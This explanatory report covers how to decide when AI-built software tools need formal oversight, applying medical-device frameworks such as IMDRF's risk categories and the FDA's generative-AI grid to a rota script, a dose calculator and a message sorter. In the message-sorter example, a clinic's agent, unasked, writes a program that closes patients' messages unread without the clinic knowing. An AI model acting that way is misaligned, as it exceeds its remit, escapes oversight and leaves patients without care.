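# Setting the thresholds at which an AI-built tool should fall under formal oversight

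## What an AI-built tool is and what formal oversight of it involves

An AI-built tool is software that an AI model has mostly written, either at a person's request or for an AI system's own work. Formal oversight is any requirement beyond the builder's own judgment, from registering the tool to getting an authority's approval before anyone uses it. Most software has never been subject to such requirements. Software in medicine, aviation and banking often has, because its mistakes are expensive or dangerous, and regulators in those fields have had to decide which programs to oversee. They assumed that software was slow and costly to make, which is no longer true.

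Coding agents write most of the code in AI-built tools. *Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) defines a coding agent as a large language model (the kind of AI model behind chatbots) that runs in a loop, with access to tools, to complete a given goal. The model proposes a step, such as editing a file or running a test. A surrounding program carries out the step and feeds the result back to the model, and this repeats until the model signals that the task is complete. Some developers approve every action, while others set the agent to accept whatever the model proposes and look only at the result.

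### Three tools

**(a) The rota script.** A ward manager asks a coding assistant for a script that turns the staff rota spreadsheet into one page per nurse. The job takes ten minutes, and nobody outside the ward will see the script.

**(b) The dose calculator.** A clinician, also working with a coding assistant, builds a calculator that adjusts drug doses for kidney function. Weak kidneys clear many drugs slowly, so a normal dose can build up to a harmful level. A common way to estimate clearance is the Cockcroft–Gault formula:

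$$\text{clearance (mL/min)} = \frac{(140 - \text{age}) \times \text{weight (kg)}}{72 \times \text{blood creatinine (mg/dL)}} \quad (\times\, 0.85 \text{ for women})$$

For a woman of 80 who weighs 60 kg and has a creatinine of 1.5, the correct result is about 28. If the AI model left out the factor for women, the calculator would show 33, which looks just as plausible. The US label for enoxaparin, a common blood thinner, halves the daily treatment dose for results below 30, so this patient would get twice the dose she should.

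**(c) The message sorter.** A clinic has an agent manage its inbox. The agent writes a program that scores each patient's message for urgency, passes those with high scores to a nurse and closes the rest unread. Nobody asked for the program, and the clinic may not know it exists. If a patient writes that her new tablets make her "a bit tired" and the message scores low, no human reads it.

Clinicians have already built dose calculators for tapering prednisone, a steroid that patients must come off gradually, according to *The software we deserve*, a Canadian opinion piece in Healthy Debate. Its contributors put the cost of a prototype at under US$30. They also want such tools kept away from personal health information, a limit that would be hard to keep once someone connected a dose calculator to patient records. In *I'm a GP who's built 10 apps*, Blashki (2025), an Australian family doctor,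 describes making most of the ten in two or three days each. One checks whether a doctor's management plan fits the guidelines. Blashki admits to not fully understanding the code.

### Why medical devices are the model

The three tools can harm people only indirectly, by giving someone a wrong answer or none. Medical-device regulators have been grading software of that sort for over a decade. In its *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software in Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2025), the Medical Device Coordination Group, a committee of European Union member states, attributes much of the risk of medical software to incorrect, incomplete or delayed information. The dose calculator's fault is incorrect information, and the message sorter's is delay, possibly indefinite.

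Regulators also have a shared method, a grid published in 2014 by the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a voluntary group of regulators. The grid ranks software by what people use its output for and how serious the patient's situation is. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reproduces it in its *Global Approach to Software as a Medical Device*. Neither criterion depends on who or what wrote the code, which is much of the reason to try the method on AI-built tools.

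The comparison is weakest where device law is written for products that have a named maker and a stated purpose and change little after release. The message sorter has no maker in the ordinary sense and no label, and the agent could rewrite it overnight.

### Intended purpose, qualification and classification

Device law starts from a tool's intended purpose, meaning the use its maker has in mind, as shown by the label, the instructions, the sales material and the maker's own clinical evaluation. The same code can therefore have different purposes. The dose calculator has a teaching purpose if the clinician offers it to pharmacy students as an exercise, but a medical purpose if the clinician offers it to colleagues for prescribing.

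A product's purpose is the basis for two decisions. The first, called qualification, is whether the rules apply to the product. If they do, the second, called classification, is which risk class the product belongs to, which determines how much its maker must do to comply.

The Medical Device Coordination Group breaks qualification into five steps:

1. Is the product software, meaning instructions that turn input data into output data?
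2. Is it an accessory to a medical device, or does it drive or influence one? If so, it comes under the device rules by that route.
3. Does it do more to data than store, archive, transmit, compress without loss or simply search?
4. Does it act for the benefit of individual patients?
5. Does it have a medical purpose of its own, such as diagnosis, monitoring or treatment?

The rota script is not a medical device, because the committee lists staff planning among the non-medical purposes, along with invoicing and e-mail. The dose calculator is one, since the committee's examples include software that analyses a patient's data and suggests dose adjustments for people with kidney impairment. The closest example to the message sorter is a laboratory module that judges how critical the requested tests are and automatically reorders the queue using patient data, which is a medical device. Sorting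 messages by urgency and closing some of them looks like the same activity with higher stakes, so by analogy the sorter is probably a medical device too. An ordinary messaging system, which only carries the text, is not.

The committee states that the risk of harm, even from a malfunction, is not a criterion for qualification. A bug in the rota script could drop a night shift from an intensive-care unit, and the script would still fall outside the device rules because scheduling staff is not a medical purpose. Risk is considered only at classification, when European software is placed in class I, IIa, IIb or III.

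The maker is the first to decide whether a product is a medical device and, if so, which class it belongs in. *Qualification and classification of medical devices*, from Ireland's device regulator, the HPRA, makes manufacturers responsible for getting both decisions right. Wrongly concluding that a product is not a device is the more serious mistake, because the maker then has no obligations under device law and the regulator may never hear of the product. A maker who picks too low a class still has some obligations, and a regulator can find the product and correct the class.

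### The forms of oversight, from lightest to heaviest

US fees give a rough idea of what each form of oversight costs. The FDA charged most device establishments $11,423 for annual registration in fiscal 2026, according to its *Medical Device User Fee Amendments (MDUFA)*. Lachman Consultants' *FDA Announces FY2027 MDUFA Fees* (2026) reports that the fee rose by 17% for fiscal 2027, which began in October. The other amounts below come from *FDA unveils FY 2027 user fee rates* by RAPS, a professional society for people who work in regulation.

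| Form | What the builder has to do | US fee, fiscal 2027 (small-business rate) | What it can find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | Put the tool, its purpose and a responsible person on a list | About $13,400 a year per establishment | No faults; it shows who to call, and which tools exist |
| Documented self-declaration | Write down the purpose, the tests and the known limits, and sign | No review fee; staff time | Faults the builder thinks to look for |
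| Independent review | Give the evidence to someone with no stake in the tool | $28,653 ($7,163) for a 510(k) | Faults the builder did not think of |
| Approval before use | Keep the tool out of use until an authority agrees | $191,020 ($47,755) for a De Novo request; $636,732 ($159,183) for a full application | The same faults, before anyone relies on the tool, and gaps in the evidence that it works |
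| Required monitoring | Record and report errors for as long as the tool runs | $22,286 ($5,572) a year for periodic reports | Faults that appear only in use |

In a 510(k) submission, the maker argues that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. A De Novo request is for a new kind of device that has low or moderate risk and no such predecessor. The maker needs a decision on either one before selling the device, so American practice combines review and approval. In the European Union, the maker of class I software normally signs its own declaration, while an independent organisation called a notified body assesses software in higher classes.

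The calculator's missing 0.85 multiplier for female patients shows what spending on each form of oversight achieves. Registration would leave the fault in place, but after an overdose it would help the hospital work out who else was using the calculator. Self-declaration would catch the fault if the clinician tested the program on a female patient and compared the answer with a hand calculation, but the clinician choosing the tests is the same one who did not notice the omission. An outside pharmacist with a sheet of worked examples would probably find it within an hour. Approval guarantees that the pharmacist checks the calculator before the first patient is dosed, but it does not make the check more thorough. Monitoring catches other problems, such as the calculator still using an old cut-off after a drug's maker revises the label.

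The fees understate the cost of device regulation because they leave out the work of producing the evidence. They also don't rise in step with the duties. A small firm pays less for a 510(k) than for a year's registration, unless the FDA waives the registration fee for hardship, which it can do only after the first year. And the fees are set for companies with a product to sell, whereas a hospital could keep a register of its own AI-built tools in a shared spreadsheet. The order of the duties and the gaps between them carry over from medical devices much more than the dollar amounts do.

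### Two errors, and why reviewing everything fails

A threshold is the rule that decides which duties apply to which tools, and it can capture too little or too much. Under-capture leaves a risky tool without review, as when the message sorter runs for a year in the agent's working folder and nobody else knows about it. Over-capture puts a tool through a review that its risk does not justify, as when the ward manager has to file a form and wait three weeks for a page layout. Under-capture sometimes harms someone and leads to an inquiry. The harm from over-capture is harder to see, because it is mostly that people don't build useful tools, or build them and keep quiet about them.

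There is too much AI-written software to avoid under-capture by reviewing everything. GitHub, the largest code-hosting platform, counted 110 million pull requests (proposed changes to a program) in September 2026 that began with an agent's draft. They were more than 40% of the platform's total, up from 17% in March, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026). EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) reports that AI generated 75% of new code at Google by April, subject to engineers' approval.

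These figures are not a count of tools, because a pull request usually changes an existing program and one tool may go through hundreds. They also miss some of the agents' work. Rojas (2026) points out in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* that GitHub treats its share as a minimum, because it covers only agents that GitHub can detect. Robbes and colleagues note that developers can switch off the traces that identify an agent. A calculator on a clinician's laptop, or a script that an agent writes and runs while doing another task, may never reach GitHub.

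Outside review would be unmanageable even if only a tiny fraction of agents' pull requests needed it. The FDA handled 4,151 510(k) submissions and 69 De Novo requests in all of fiscal 2025, according to its *Medical Device User Fee Amendments FY2028-2032 (MDUFA VI)*. At September's rate, agents open 4,151 pull requests in under two minutes. If only one in ten thousand pull requests marked a new tool in need of outside review, there would be 11,000 tools to review each month, more than the number of 510(k) submissions the FDA handles in two and a half years at its 2025 rate.

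Coding agents are already straining code review inside companies. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, followed 718 firms and compared early adopters of coding agents with firms that adopted them later or not at all. Agents raised the number of pull requests by 23% and the lines of code by 30%. Finished work, measured by the number of tasks firms closed, showed no statistically significant rise, and the researchers could rule out a gain of more than 12%. They attribute the gap to code review, because reviews took longer, drew more comments and sent a larger share of changes back for revision. These were routine checks by colleagues who knew the program, and judging the safety of a stranger's tool is harder. The data end in March 2026, before agents' share of pull requests on GitHub more than doubled.

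Suppose a hospital facing the same problem has one reviewer, who needs a full day to check a tool properly and so checks about twenty a month. If staff and agents build four hundred a month, the reviewer can check one in twenty properly or spend twenty-four minutes on each. That is far more time than a rota script needs, but for the dose calculator it may only be long enough to open the program and confirm that it gives the right answer for one male patient.

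Universal review would also discourage builders from reporting their tools. When a prototype costs $30 and the cheapest outside review on the FDA's scale costs a small firm $7,163, many people with a harmless tool will not report it, and neither will some people with a dangerous one. The reviewer then spends the month on the tools that conscientious builders submit, including rota scripts, while the message sorter keeps closing messages unreviewed.

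## Grading software by what its output is used for and how serious the situation is

A hospital with one reviewer and four hundred new tools a month has to rank the tools before anyone examines them. It can do this without reading the code by using the device regulators' grid from IMDRF's *Software as a Medical Device* (2014), usually known by its document number, N12.

N12 covers software as a medical device, meaning software that serves a medical purpose without being part of a hardware device. This includes a phone app that displays MRI scans for diagnosis, but not the program that runs an infusion pump's motor, because the pump cannot work without it.

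IMDRF lists sixteen things that can make medical software more or less dangerous. They include how fragile the patient is, how good the clinical evidence is, how much the user can see of the program's methods, and whether the user could spot a wrong answer. A maker's description of the intended use shows only some of these, and IMDRF condensed those into two factors. The rest still affect safety but don't change the software's category.

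### The two scales

One factor is the significance of the information, which is how directly the output leads to action. It has three levels:

- Software that *treats or diagnoses* gives an output that someone will act on immediately or soon. This level includes programs that deliver therapy through a connected device, and programs that detect or screen for a disease.
- Software that *drives clinical management* guides the next test or treatment. It might help a clinician use a drug safely, predict the risk of a disease, pick up early signs of one, or sort patients by urgency.
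- Software that *informs clinical management* triggers no immediate or near-term action. It might list treatment options or gather a patient's readings in one place.

The other factor is the state of the patient's situation or condition. IMDRF defines its three levels by several features at once:

| Situation | Condition | Treatment | Time pressure | Patients | Users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Life-threatening, whether or not it is curable | Major | Sometimes urgent, which can leave the user no time to reflect on the output | Fragile, such as children | Trained specialists |
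| Serious | Moderate in progression, often curable | Not major | Not normally urgent, so the user can catch a wrong recommendation | Not fragile | Specialists or lay people |
| Non-serious | Slow and predictable; perhaps incurable but manageable | Minor, normally non-invasive | The user can catch a wrong recommendation | People who may not be patients at all | Specialists or lay people |

The situation scale therefore reflects both how much harm a patient could suffer and whether the user would have time to notice a mistake. IMDRF gives no rule for situations that the columns would place at different levels, such as a slow-growing cancer in an otherwise fit adult.

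### The nine cells

Combining the two scales gives nine cells, which IMDRF sorts into four categories, from I (low impact) to IV (very high impact).

| Situation | Treat or diagnose (3) | Drive (2) | Inform (1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical (3) | IV | III | II |
| Serious (2) | III | II | I |
| Non-serious (1) | II | I | I |

The numbers in brackets are not in N12. With them, a short formula reproduces the whole table. If *a* is the score for significance and *b* the score for the situation, then

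$$\text{category} = \max(1,\; a + b - 2)$$

IMDRF published only the table, so the formula is an unofficial interpretation of it. One of IMDRF's examples is software that distinguishes a stroke caused by a clot from one caused by bleeding, so that doctors know whether to give a clot-dissolving drug. It scores 3 for diagnosing and 3 for a critical situation, and 3 + 3 − 2 gives category IV. A program that stores old blood-pressure readings for a later appointment scores 1 for informing care and 2 for what IMDRF counts as a serious situation, and 1 + 2 − 2 gives category I.

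The formula shows that one step on either scale changes the category by one, except at the bottom corner. A program that treats a trivial complaint, one that guides care for a moderate illness and one that offers background reading on a deadly disease all fall into category II. IMDRF judged that these three deserve equal attention when it filled in the table, and N12 has no accident data to support that judgement. The categories also give only an order, so nothing in N12 supports calling category IV twice as dangerous as category II.

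The "max(1, …)" part changes the score in only one cell. Software that merely informs in a non-serious situation would otherwise score 0, which could naturally mean "no oversight needed", but IMDRF puts it in category I. So the table ranks programs that already count as medical devices and can't be used to decide which programs need no oversight. That decision has to be made earlier, at qualification.

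IMDRF's examples include three programs that calculate a person's risk of a future disease. The one for colorectal cancer in a high-risk population is in category III, the one for stroke or heart disease is in category II, and the one for migraine in healthy people is in category I. The calculations could be almost identical, so the programs differ mainly in the disease and who might get it.

### Rules for using the table

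A maker begins with what IMDRF calls a definition statement, which has three parts. Part A gives the significance of the information, using the first scale above, and part B gives the situation. Part C describes the core functionality, meaning the few features the program needs to do its job. Parts A and B determine the category. If the maker later changes the program, it uses part C to check whether parts A and B still hold.

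Four rules cover the awkward cases:

1. If the statement covers several situations, the most serious one sets the category. IMDRF applies this to a program that recommends diagnoses from blood tests for kidney function, heart risk and anaemia. Some of those conditions may be non-serious, but the program is in category II because others are serious.
2. If lay people will use the software in a serious situation without support from specialists, the grader treats the situation as critical.
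3. A program keeps its own category when it becomes a module in a larger system or exchanges data with other devices.
4. If a change to the software alters the definition statement, the maker grades it again.

The module rule prevents a low-risk part from inheriting the category of the system around it. It also lets a maker split a system into pieces and grade each one separately, which works well only if someone also checks what the pieces do together. IMDRF warns that connected medical software can behave in ways that hardware usually does not.

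The lay-user rule is hard to apply. IMDRF puts an app that calculates mealtime insulin doses for people with diabetes in category II, as an aid to treatment in a serious situation. If those people use the app alone, the lay-user rule would make the situation critical and put the app in category III. The example does not mention whether a diabetes nurse or anyone else supports them, so it is unclear whether IMDRF assumed such support or overlooked its own rule. IMDRF's placement of sound therapy for tinnitus (ringing in the ears) in category III is also puzzling, because it describes the treatment as a minor intervention, which by its own definitions points to a non-serious situation and category II.

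IMDRF states in N12 that its framework is not a regulatory classification, and it did not intend the categories to carry legal duties. It compares them to the protection classes for lasers, which sort products by hazard without determining who must inspect them. It also asks for further work before anyone uses the approach for regulation. A hospital could use the table to rank its AI-built tools, but it would have to decide for itself what oversight each category requires.

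### How one verb decides the category

Two of IMDRF's examples involve skin lesions that may be cancer. A program in category IV measures a lesion's fractal dimension (roughly, how irregular its shape is), maps its growth patterns and identifies it as malignant or benign. A program in category III takes pictures, tracks growth and supplies other data to *supplement* the information a clinician uses to make that decision.

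Both programs address the same question about the same disease, and IMDRF treats the situation as critical in both cases. The drop from category IV to III comes entirely from the first scale, because one program diagnoses and the other aids a diagnosis. The programs do differ in more than wording, since one produces a folder of photographs and the other an automated verdict. But if the maker of the fractal program left the code alone and rewrote its definition statement to read "aids clinicians in diagnosing skin lesions", the program would move to category III, because IMDRF's definitions class that use as driving clinical management. If the statement read "provides information about lesion structure for later consideration", there would be a case for category II.

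The rewording might be honest. A dermatologist who examines the lesion, takes a biopsy and glances at the map is using it as an aid. But a family doctor who sees the word "benign" on the screen at the end of a long clinic may send the patient home because of it, even if the statement calls the software an aid. IMDRF warns in N12 that users can come to rely on software over time and stop questioning its output. That reliance doesn't affect the category, which depends on the intended use as written by the maker. A maker who wants fewer duties therefore has a reason to choose the milder verb.

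With AI-built tools, often nobody has specified what role the output will play in care. A clinician who asks a coding assistant for "something that works out doses" has not decided whether the result will drive treatment or inform it. A hospital using the N12 table would have to ask the clinician to state which, and would do well to compare the answer with what the screen shows.

### Grading the dose calculator and the message sorter

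N12, too, leaves out workflow software such as scheduling, so the rota script needs no grade. For the dose calculator, the clinician's definition statement might read as follows: *The calculator helps hospital clinicians choose drug doses for stable adults with reduced kidney function. It estimates kidney clearance and shows the matching dose from the drug's label.*

IMDRF lists helping a clinician use a drug safely as an example of driving clinical management, so *a* is 2. The situation looks serious by comparison with IMDRF's kidney-function and insulin examples, so *b* is also 2, and 2 + 2 − 2 gives category II. A strict grader could object that an 80-year-old with weak kidneys who needs a blood thinner is fragile and that her clot could kill her, which would make the situation critical and the category III. The clinician could meet this objection by leaving blood thinners out of the statement,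 provided the calculator then refuses to handle them.

Suppose the clinician puts the calculator on a public web page so that patients can check their own doses. Patients are lay users without trained supervision, so the situation, previously rated serious, now counts as critical. This raises *b* to 3 and moves the calculator from category II to category III, even though its code hasn't changed. The category is higher because patients are less likely to catch errors such as the missing factor of 0.85 for women. A pharmacist who knows the formula has some chance of noticing that 33 is too high for this patient, but the patient herself has almost none.

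N12 grades the damage that a wrong answer could do, so the calculator falls in category II whether or not the factor is missing. The category therefore doesn't indicate whether the calculator's answers are right.

The message sorter is harder to grade. Patients can write to a clinic about anything, including chest pain, so the highest-category rule makes the situation critical. IMDRF lists sorting patients by urgency among the activities that drive clinical management, which would put the sorter in category III. That category is reasonable for the messages the sorter passes to a nurse, because the nurse reads them and decides what to do.

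IMDRF's scale gives an answer that makes little sense for the messages the sorter closes. The scale measures how significant information is to a healthcare decision, on the assumption that the information reaches somebody. When the sorter closes the message about new tablets and tiredness, no one receives any information, and the patient gets no care because no one knows she asked. The nearest level is "treat or diagnose", which includes software that delivers therapy through a connected device, but closing a message delivers no therapy. Nobody intended the sorter as a screening test, though one could argue that it has in effect screened the patient for urgent illness and found none, which would make it category IV. The table has no cell for a program that makes an administrative decision with medical consequences and carries it out alone.

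A more basic obstacle is that the sorter has no definition statement, so someone at the clinic has to find the sorter and write one before anyone can grade it.

### What IMDRF added in 2025

IMDRF returned to the subject in January 2025 with *Characterization Considerations for Medical Device Software and Software-Specific Risk* (N81), which is wider in scope than N12 because it includes software inside hardware devices. During the consultation, EFPIA, the European drug industry's federation, reported that some readers thought the draft replaced N12 and its four categories, and proposed a sentence saying it did not. The final version includes such a sentence, so N12's table still applies and N81 supplements it.

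N81 mostly lists features that a maker should describe, with questions about how each one could lead to harm. Three of the features go well beyond N12.

| Feature | Options in N81 | Dose calculator | Message sorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Non-autonomous; supervised; conditionally autonomous; autonomous | Non-autonomous: the clinician considers the output before deciding | Conditionally autonomous: it acts alone on some messages and sends others to a nurse |
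| Explainability | Explained; partly explained; not explained | Explained, if the screen shows the formula and the inputs | Unexplained, if a language model produces the score |
| Control of changes | By the maker; by the user; by the software itself | By the clinician who built it | Unclear, since the agent that wrote it can rewrite it |

The entry for autonomy provides what the message sorter lacked in N12. IMDRF's example of conditional autonomy is software that filters out normal findings by itself and calls in a clinician for abnormal ones. The sorter works in almost exactly the same way, with "not urgent" in place of "normal".

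IMDRF also gives an example with the same structure, a program that searches patients' records for signs of prediabetes and shows a clinician only those who score above a threshold. IMDRF notes that patients below the threshold could miss out on care because nobody reviews their cases. It still judges the risk to be fairly low, because prediabetes is not urgent and patients' ordinary check-ups offer another chance to find it. In IMDRF's phrase, the software is not a single point of failure. Neither reason applies to the message sorter, because some messages are urgent and a patient who has written to the clinic may well wait for a reply before trying anything else.

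N81 does not turn any of this into a number. IMDRF does not prescribe one correct category for any device, and it doubts that completely rigid categories are always possible or useful. With N81, a grader can describe the sorter accurately but has no rule for how much its autonomy should raise its category.

Two pieces of advice in N81 about estimating risk are more immediately usable. One deals with the chance that the software goes wrong. Risk managers usually combine the probability of a harm with its severity, and for software the probability has two parts:

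$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{software fails}) \times P(\text{harm} \mid \text{software fails})$$

IMDRF says there is no broad agreement on how to quantify the probability of a software failure. It suggests setting that probability to 1 and estimating the rest from other factors where possible. The grader therefore assumes that the program will give a wrong answer and asks what would happen next.

Some invented numbers illustrate the effect on the dose calculator. Suppose the clinician thinks the code has a one in a hundred chance of containing a serious fault, and that colleagues would catch nine wrong doses out of ten. Multiplying 0.01 by 0.1 gives a risk of one in a thousand, which sounds tolerable. If the probability of failure is set to 1 instead, the risk is one in ten. The "one in a hundred" is the less trustworthy input because it is a feeling about code that the clinician did not write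 and may not understand. The clinician could check the "nine out of ten" by showing colleagues some wrong doses and counting how many they question.

Setting the probability to 1 stops a builder from getting a tool into a lower category just by being confident in it. It also brings N81 close to N12, because the remaining factors, how directly a wrong answer leads to action and how much harm it would do, are roughly what the two scales measure. But the assumption is meant for ranking tools and poorly predicts how many people they will hurt. A hospital that used the one-in-ten figure to set its review budget would overspend, because it would be treating every program as broken. Builders also get no credit for good testing under this method, which those who test thoroughly may reasonably resent.

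IMDRF also advises grading the software before taking into account any risk controls, meaning safeguards that reduce the chance or severity of harm. If the clinic found the message sorter and had a nurse read twenty closed messages a day, the nurse might catch a badly set threshold within a week. IMDRF would still have the clinic grade the sorter as though nobody read any of them, and then consider whether the nurse's sample is enough. Otherwise the sampling could justify a low grade, and the low grade would mean that no one had to show the sampling was happening. The clinic could then drop it in a busy month without anyone grading the sorter again.

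### The FDA's two-axis grid

*Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, an August 2026 discussion paper from the FDA's device centre, proposes a grid that includes a place for software acting alone. The agency stresses that the paper is neither guidance nor a change of policy, and that it does not address whether existing law would allow the approaches in it.

The paper is about devices that use generative AI when they run, not software that an AI model wrote. The finished dose calculator is ordinary arithmetic with no AI model in it, while the message sorter may or may not call a model to score each message. The grid can still be useful for both, because a program's place on it depends on what the program does. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), a summary by an engineering and regulatory consultancy, notes that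 the evidence the FDA would expect depends on a device's position on the grid, not on whether it contains a language model.

One axis of the grid is the activity of the software, and Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) gives its four positions:

1. Informational and non-directive, such as a score for the risk of a future cardiovascular event.
2. Informational and action-directing, such as a strongly worded recommendation to seek emergency care.
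3. Action-taking under the supervision of a health professional.
4. Action-taking and fully autonomous.

Software is graded on two axes, what its output is used for and the consequence of relying on a wrong output, which ranges from limited to severe. Risk rises along both axes. One use is taking action, which includes assigning a diagnosis, prescribing a drug or starting a set of clinical orders.

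Some of the FDA's examples keep the software's activity the same and vary the seriousness of the consequences. Autonomously prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat carries less risk than autonomously starting orders for clot-dissolving treatment in a stroke. Innolitics reports that, among programs that only give information, advice to put hydrocortisone on a poison ivy rash ranks low on the grid. Advice on whether chest pain warrants a trip to the emergency department ranks high, as does advice on adjusting basal insulin, the long-acting dose that people with diabetes take to keep blood sugar steady between meals.

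The activity axis looks like N12's significance scale with two action-taking levels added, but the shared levels do not match. IMDRF lists predicting the risk of a disease under "drive", the middle of its scale, while the FDA puts the cardiovascular risk score at the bottom of its own. A hospital that used both schemes could grade the same program differently depending on which one the grader used.

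The schemes differ more deeply in what the grade is based on. Under N12 the grader works from the maker's definition statement, whereas the FDA is considering using the substance of the output. According to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), the agency sees directiveness as a continuum. An output becomes more directive as it becomes more specific, more personal and more focused on an action, even if it avoids words like "recommend" and "should". Adding "talk to your doctor" may not make it less directive. A message such as "Your symptoms match a heart attack, and minutes matter. Talk to your doctor" still directs the reader to hospital. On this approach, the maker of the skin-lesion program could not move it down the axis by changing "diagnoses" to "aids" if the screen still showed the word "malignant".

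A conversation can also become more directive as it goes on. A chatbot may begin with general facts about a drug and end by telling the user to skip tonight's dose. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA raises this problem, and Crowell & Moring add that the agency is looking at how such devices behave over realistic conversations. Testing a single question and answer would miss the change from information to instruction.

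The FDA is also asking whether the user's ability to check an output should affect the grade. Patients may be less able than clinicians to judge whether an answer is reliable, and generalists less able than specialists. Users of all kinds often have no way to verify measurements and laboratory-type results. Crowell & Moring report that the agency may therefore place functions that produce these results higher on the consequence axis, even though they don't direct anyone to act. This placement is odd, because being unable to check a number makes an injury more likely but no more severe. However, the FDA has only two axes, so it has to fit the concern into one of them, much as IMDRF included the user's chance of catching a mistake in its definitions of the patient's situation.

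For tools that decide whether someone needs care, the FDA counts errors in both directions. Sending too few people for care delays treatment, while sending too many wastes resources, worries patients and, as Hall Render note, reduces trust over time. Lowering the message sorter's threshold until it closes nothing would protect the patient with the new tablets from having her message closed, but it would also give the nurse far more messages to read, and the patient's might then wait in a long queue.

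On the FDA's grid, the sorter belongs near the top corner because it is fully autonomous for the messages it closes and the consequences could be severe. The dose calculator is informational, but its consequences could also be severe. It is less clear whether the calculator is non-directive or action-directing, and that uncertainty has become the main objection to the grid.

### The dispute over placement

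In a letter of 19 October 2026, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) supports the idea of two axes but argues that the FDA has given neither manufacturers nor its reviewers a consistent basis for placing a device on them. The Chamber agrees that "talk to your doctor" does not make an output less directive, but manufacturers learn from this only what will not work. The Chamber wants positive criteria, with worked examples from different areas of medicine, so that companies describe similar products consistently and reviewers reach the same answers about them.

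The Chamber is a business federation whose members include device makers and AI developers, and it has an interest in rules that companies can predict and plan around. The objection is a good one all the same. The dose calculator might show a bare result:

*Clearance: 28 mL/min.*

Or it might show what follows from the result:

*Clearance: 28 mL/min. Below 30: halve the daily dose.*

The longer version plainly directs action. The bare number can too, because a clinician who knows the enoxaparin label will halve the dose on seeing it, though the number means nothing to a novice. If directiveness is a continuum, as the FDA suggests, it has no natural cutoff, and anyone who needs one must choose it and publish it.

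Written definitions would help, but the insulin and tinnitus examples in N12 suggest that they would not end the arguments. IMDRF defined every level and left no gaps in its table, yet these examples are still hard to reconcile with them. Worked examples may help more than longer definitions, because a grader can ask which example a new tool most resembles, which is how the dose calculator was placed in category II.

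Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the FDA does not say how much scrutiny a tool would face in each region of the grid, or how the regions relate to the three existing classes of device in American law. The grid also does not help a developer determine whether a function is a medical device. The Chamber would prefer that the grid guide only risk management and the amount of evidence a maker needs, and not classification. It also fears that sharp lines between regions would tempt makers to design around them. RAPS's *GenAI* counts more than 500 comments on the FDA's paper, with competing views on how the agency should regulate, so the grid may change a good deal before it becomes policy, if it ever does.

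The Chamber also objects to presuming that a tool is riskier because patients use it. It contrasts a tool that collects information for a future appointment with one that recommends an immediate change of medication. The contrast is fair, and IMDRF's lay-user rule already partly accounts for it, because the rule applies only in serious situations where patients have no specialist support. The information-gathering tool would stay in category I if its users were preparing for a visit with a specialist, while the medication tool would move to a higher category if its users had no such support.

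A harder disagreement is whether the people who check a tool's output should affect its grade. The Chamber wants the grade to reflect the whole path from output to clinical action, including whether a human reviews the output and how qualified that reviewer is. IMDRF advises grading before risk controls, and a reviewer looks like a risk control. Yet IMDRF also lists autonomy as a feature of the software itself, and a program is less autonomous if a clinician must approve what it does. Both positions can work if the grader distinguishes a reviewer the software cannot bypass from one the clinic has only promised. If the message sorter could not close a message until a nurse clicked to confirm, the nurse would be part of how it works and could count towards a lower grade. The nurse who samples twenty closed messages a day, when the ward is quiet enough, would not be a reason to lower it.

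## Deciding which software stays outside regulation: the United States test

Before placing a program in IMDRF's table or on the FDA's grid, someone has to decide whether it is a medical device. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, the US Congress made that decision for clinical decision support, which is software that gives a clinician information or recommendations about a patient's care. The Act added section 520(o) to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, and paragraph (1)(E) of that section excludes some of this software from the legal definition of a device.

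Under the text on govinfo, the US government's publishing site, a software function is outside the definition if it meets all four of these criteria:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory-type test, or a pattern or signal from a system such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, either about a patient or in general.
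3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for the recommendations independently, so that the maker does not intend the professional to rely primarily on them.

If a function meets all four criteria, its maker has no duties under device law. A function with a medical purpose that fails any of them is normally a device, but the FDA may announce that it will not enforce the rules, a policy called enforcement discretion. The agency can withdraw that policy, but ending the exclusion for functions that meet all four criteria takes a formal order or a new law.

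The test applies to each function of a product separately. If a hospital's records system combines an excluded drug-label lookup with a regulated program that reads heart tracings, the FDA cannot regulate the lookup. But when the FDA assesses the heart program, it may consider how the lookup affects that program.

### What the software reads

The FDA explains how it interprets the criteria in non-binding guidance, most recently *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The agency treats the first two criteria as a pair that separates excluded software, which takes in medical information, from devices, which take in images, signals and patterns.

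- A *medical image* is a scan, or any other picture that software analyses for a medical purpose, even if someone took it for another reason.
- A *signal* usually comes from a sensor on or near the body, or from a chemical reaction in a laboratory instrument.
- A *pattern* is a series of repeated measurements, such as a heart tracing or the readings of a continuous glucose monitor. Genetic sequences count too.
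- *Medical information* is information that clinicians use in a patient's care and whose relevance has support from accepted sources, such as guidelines and peer-reviewed studies.

Two of the FDA's examples describe software that helps clinicians choose among approved cancer treatments. In the first, a clinician enters the mutation that an FDA-authorised test found in a patient with lung cancer, and the software lists the matching drugs. This function is outside the definition of a device. In the second, the software reads a file of genetic variants from a sequencing machine and uses it to recommend drugs. This software is a device because the file is a pattern, although its advice has much the same form as in the first example.

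The boundary is less clear for repeated measurements. Daily blood results for a hospital patient count as medical information, but hourly pulse and oxygen readings count as a pattern, and so do five consecutive intervals between heartbeats. The FDA acknowledges a continuum and sets no numerical cutoff. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2022), the transcript of an October 2022 webinar, records an official's rule of thumb that clinicians might mention in a hallway that a patient's blood pressure is rising, but would not normally go through hundreds of readings.

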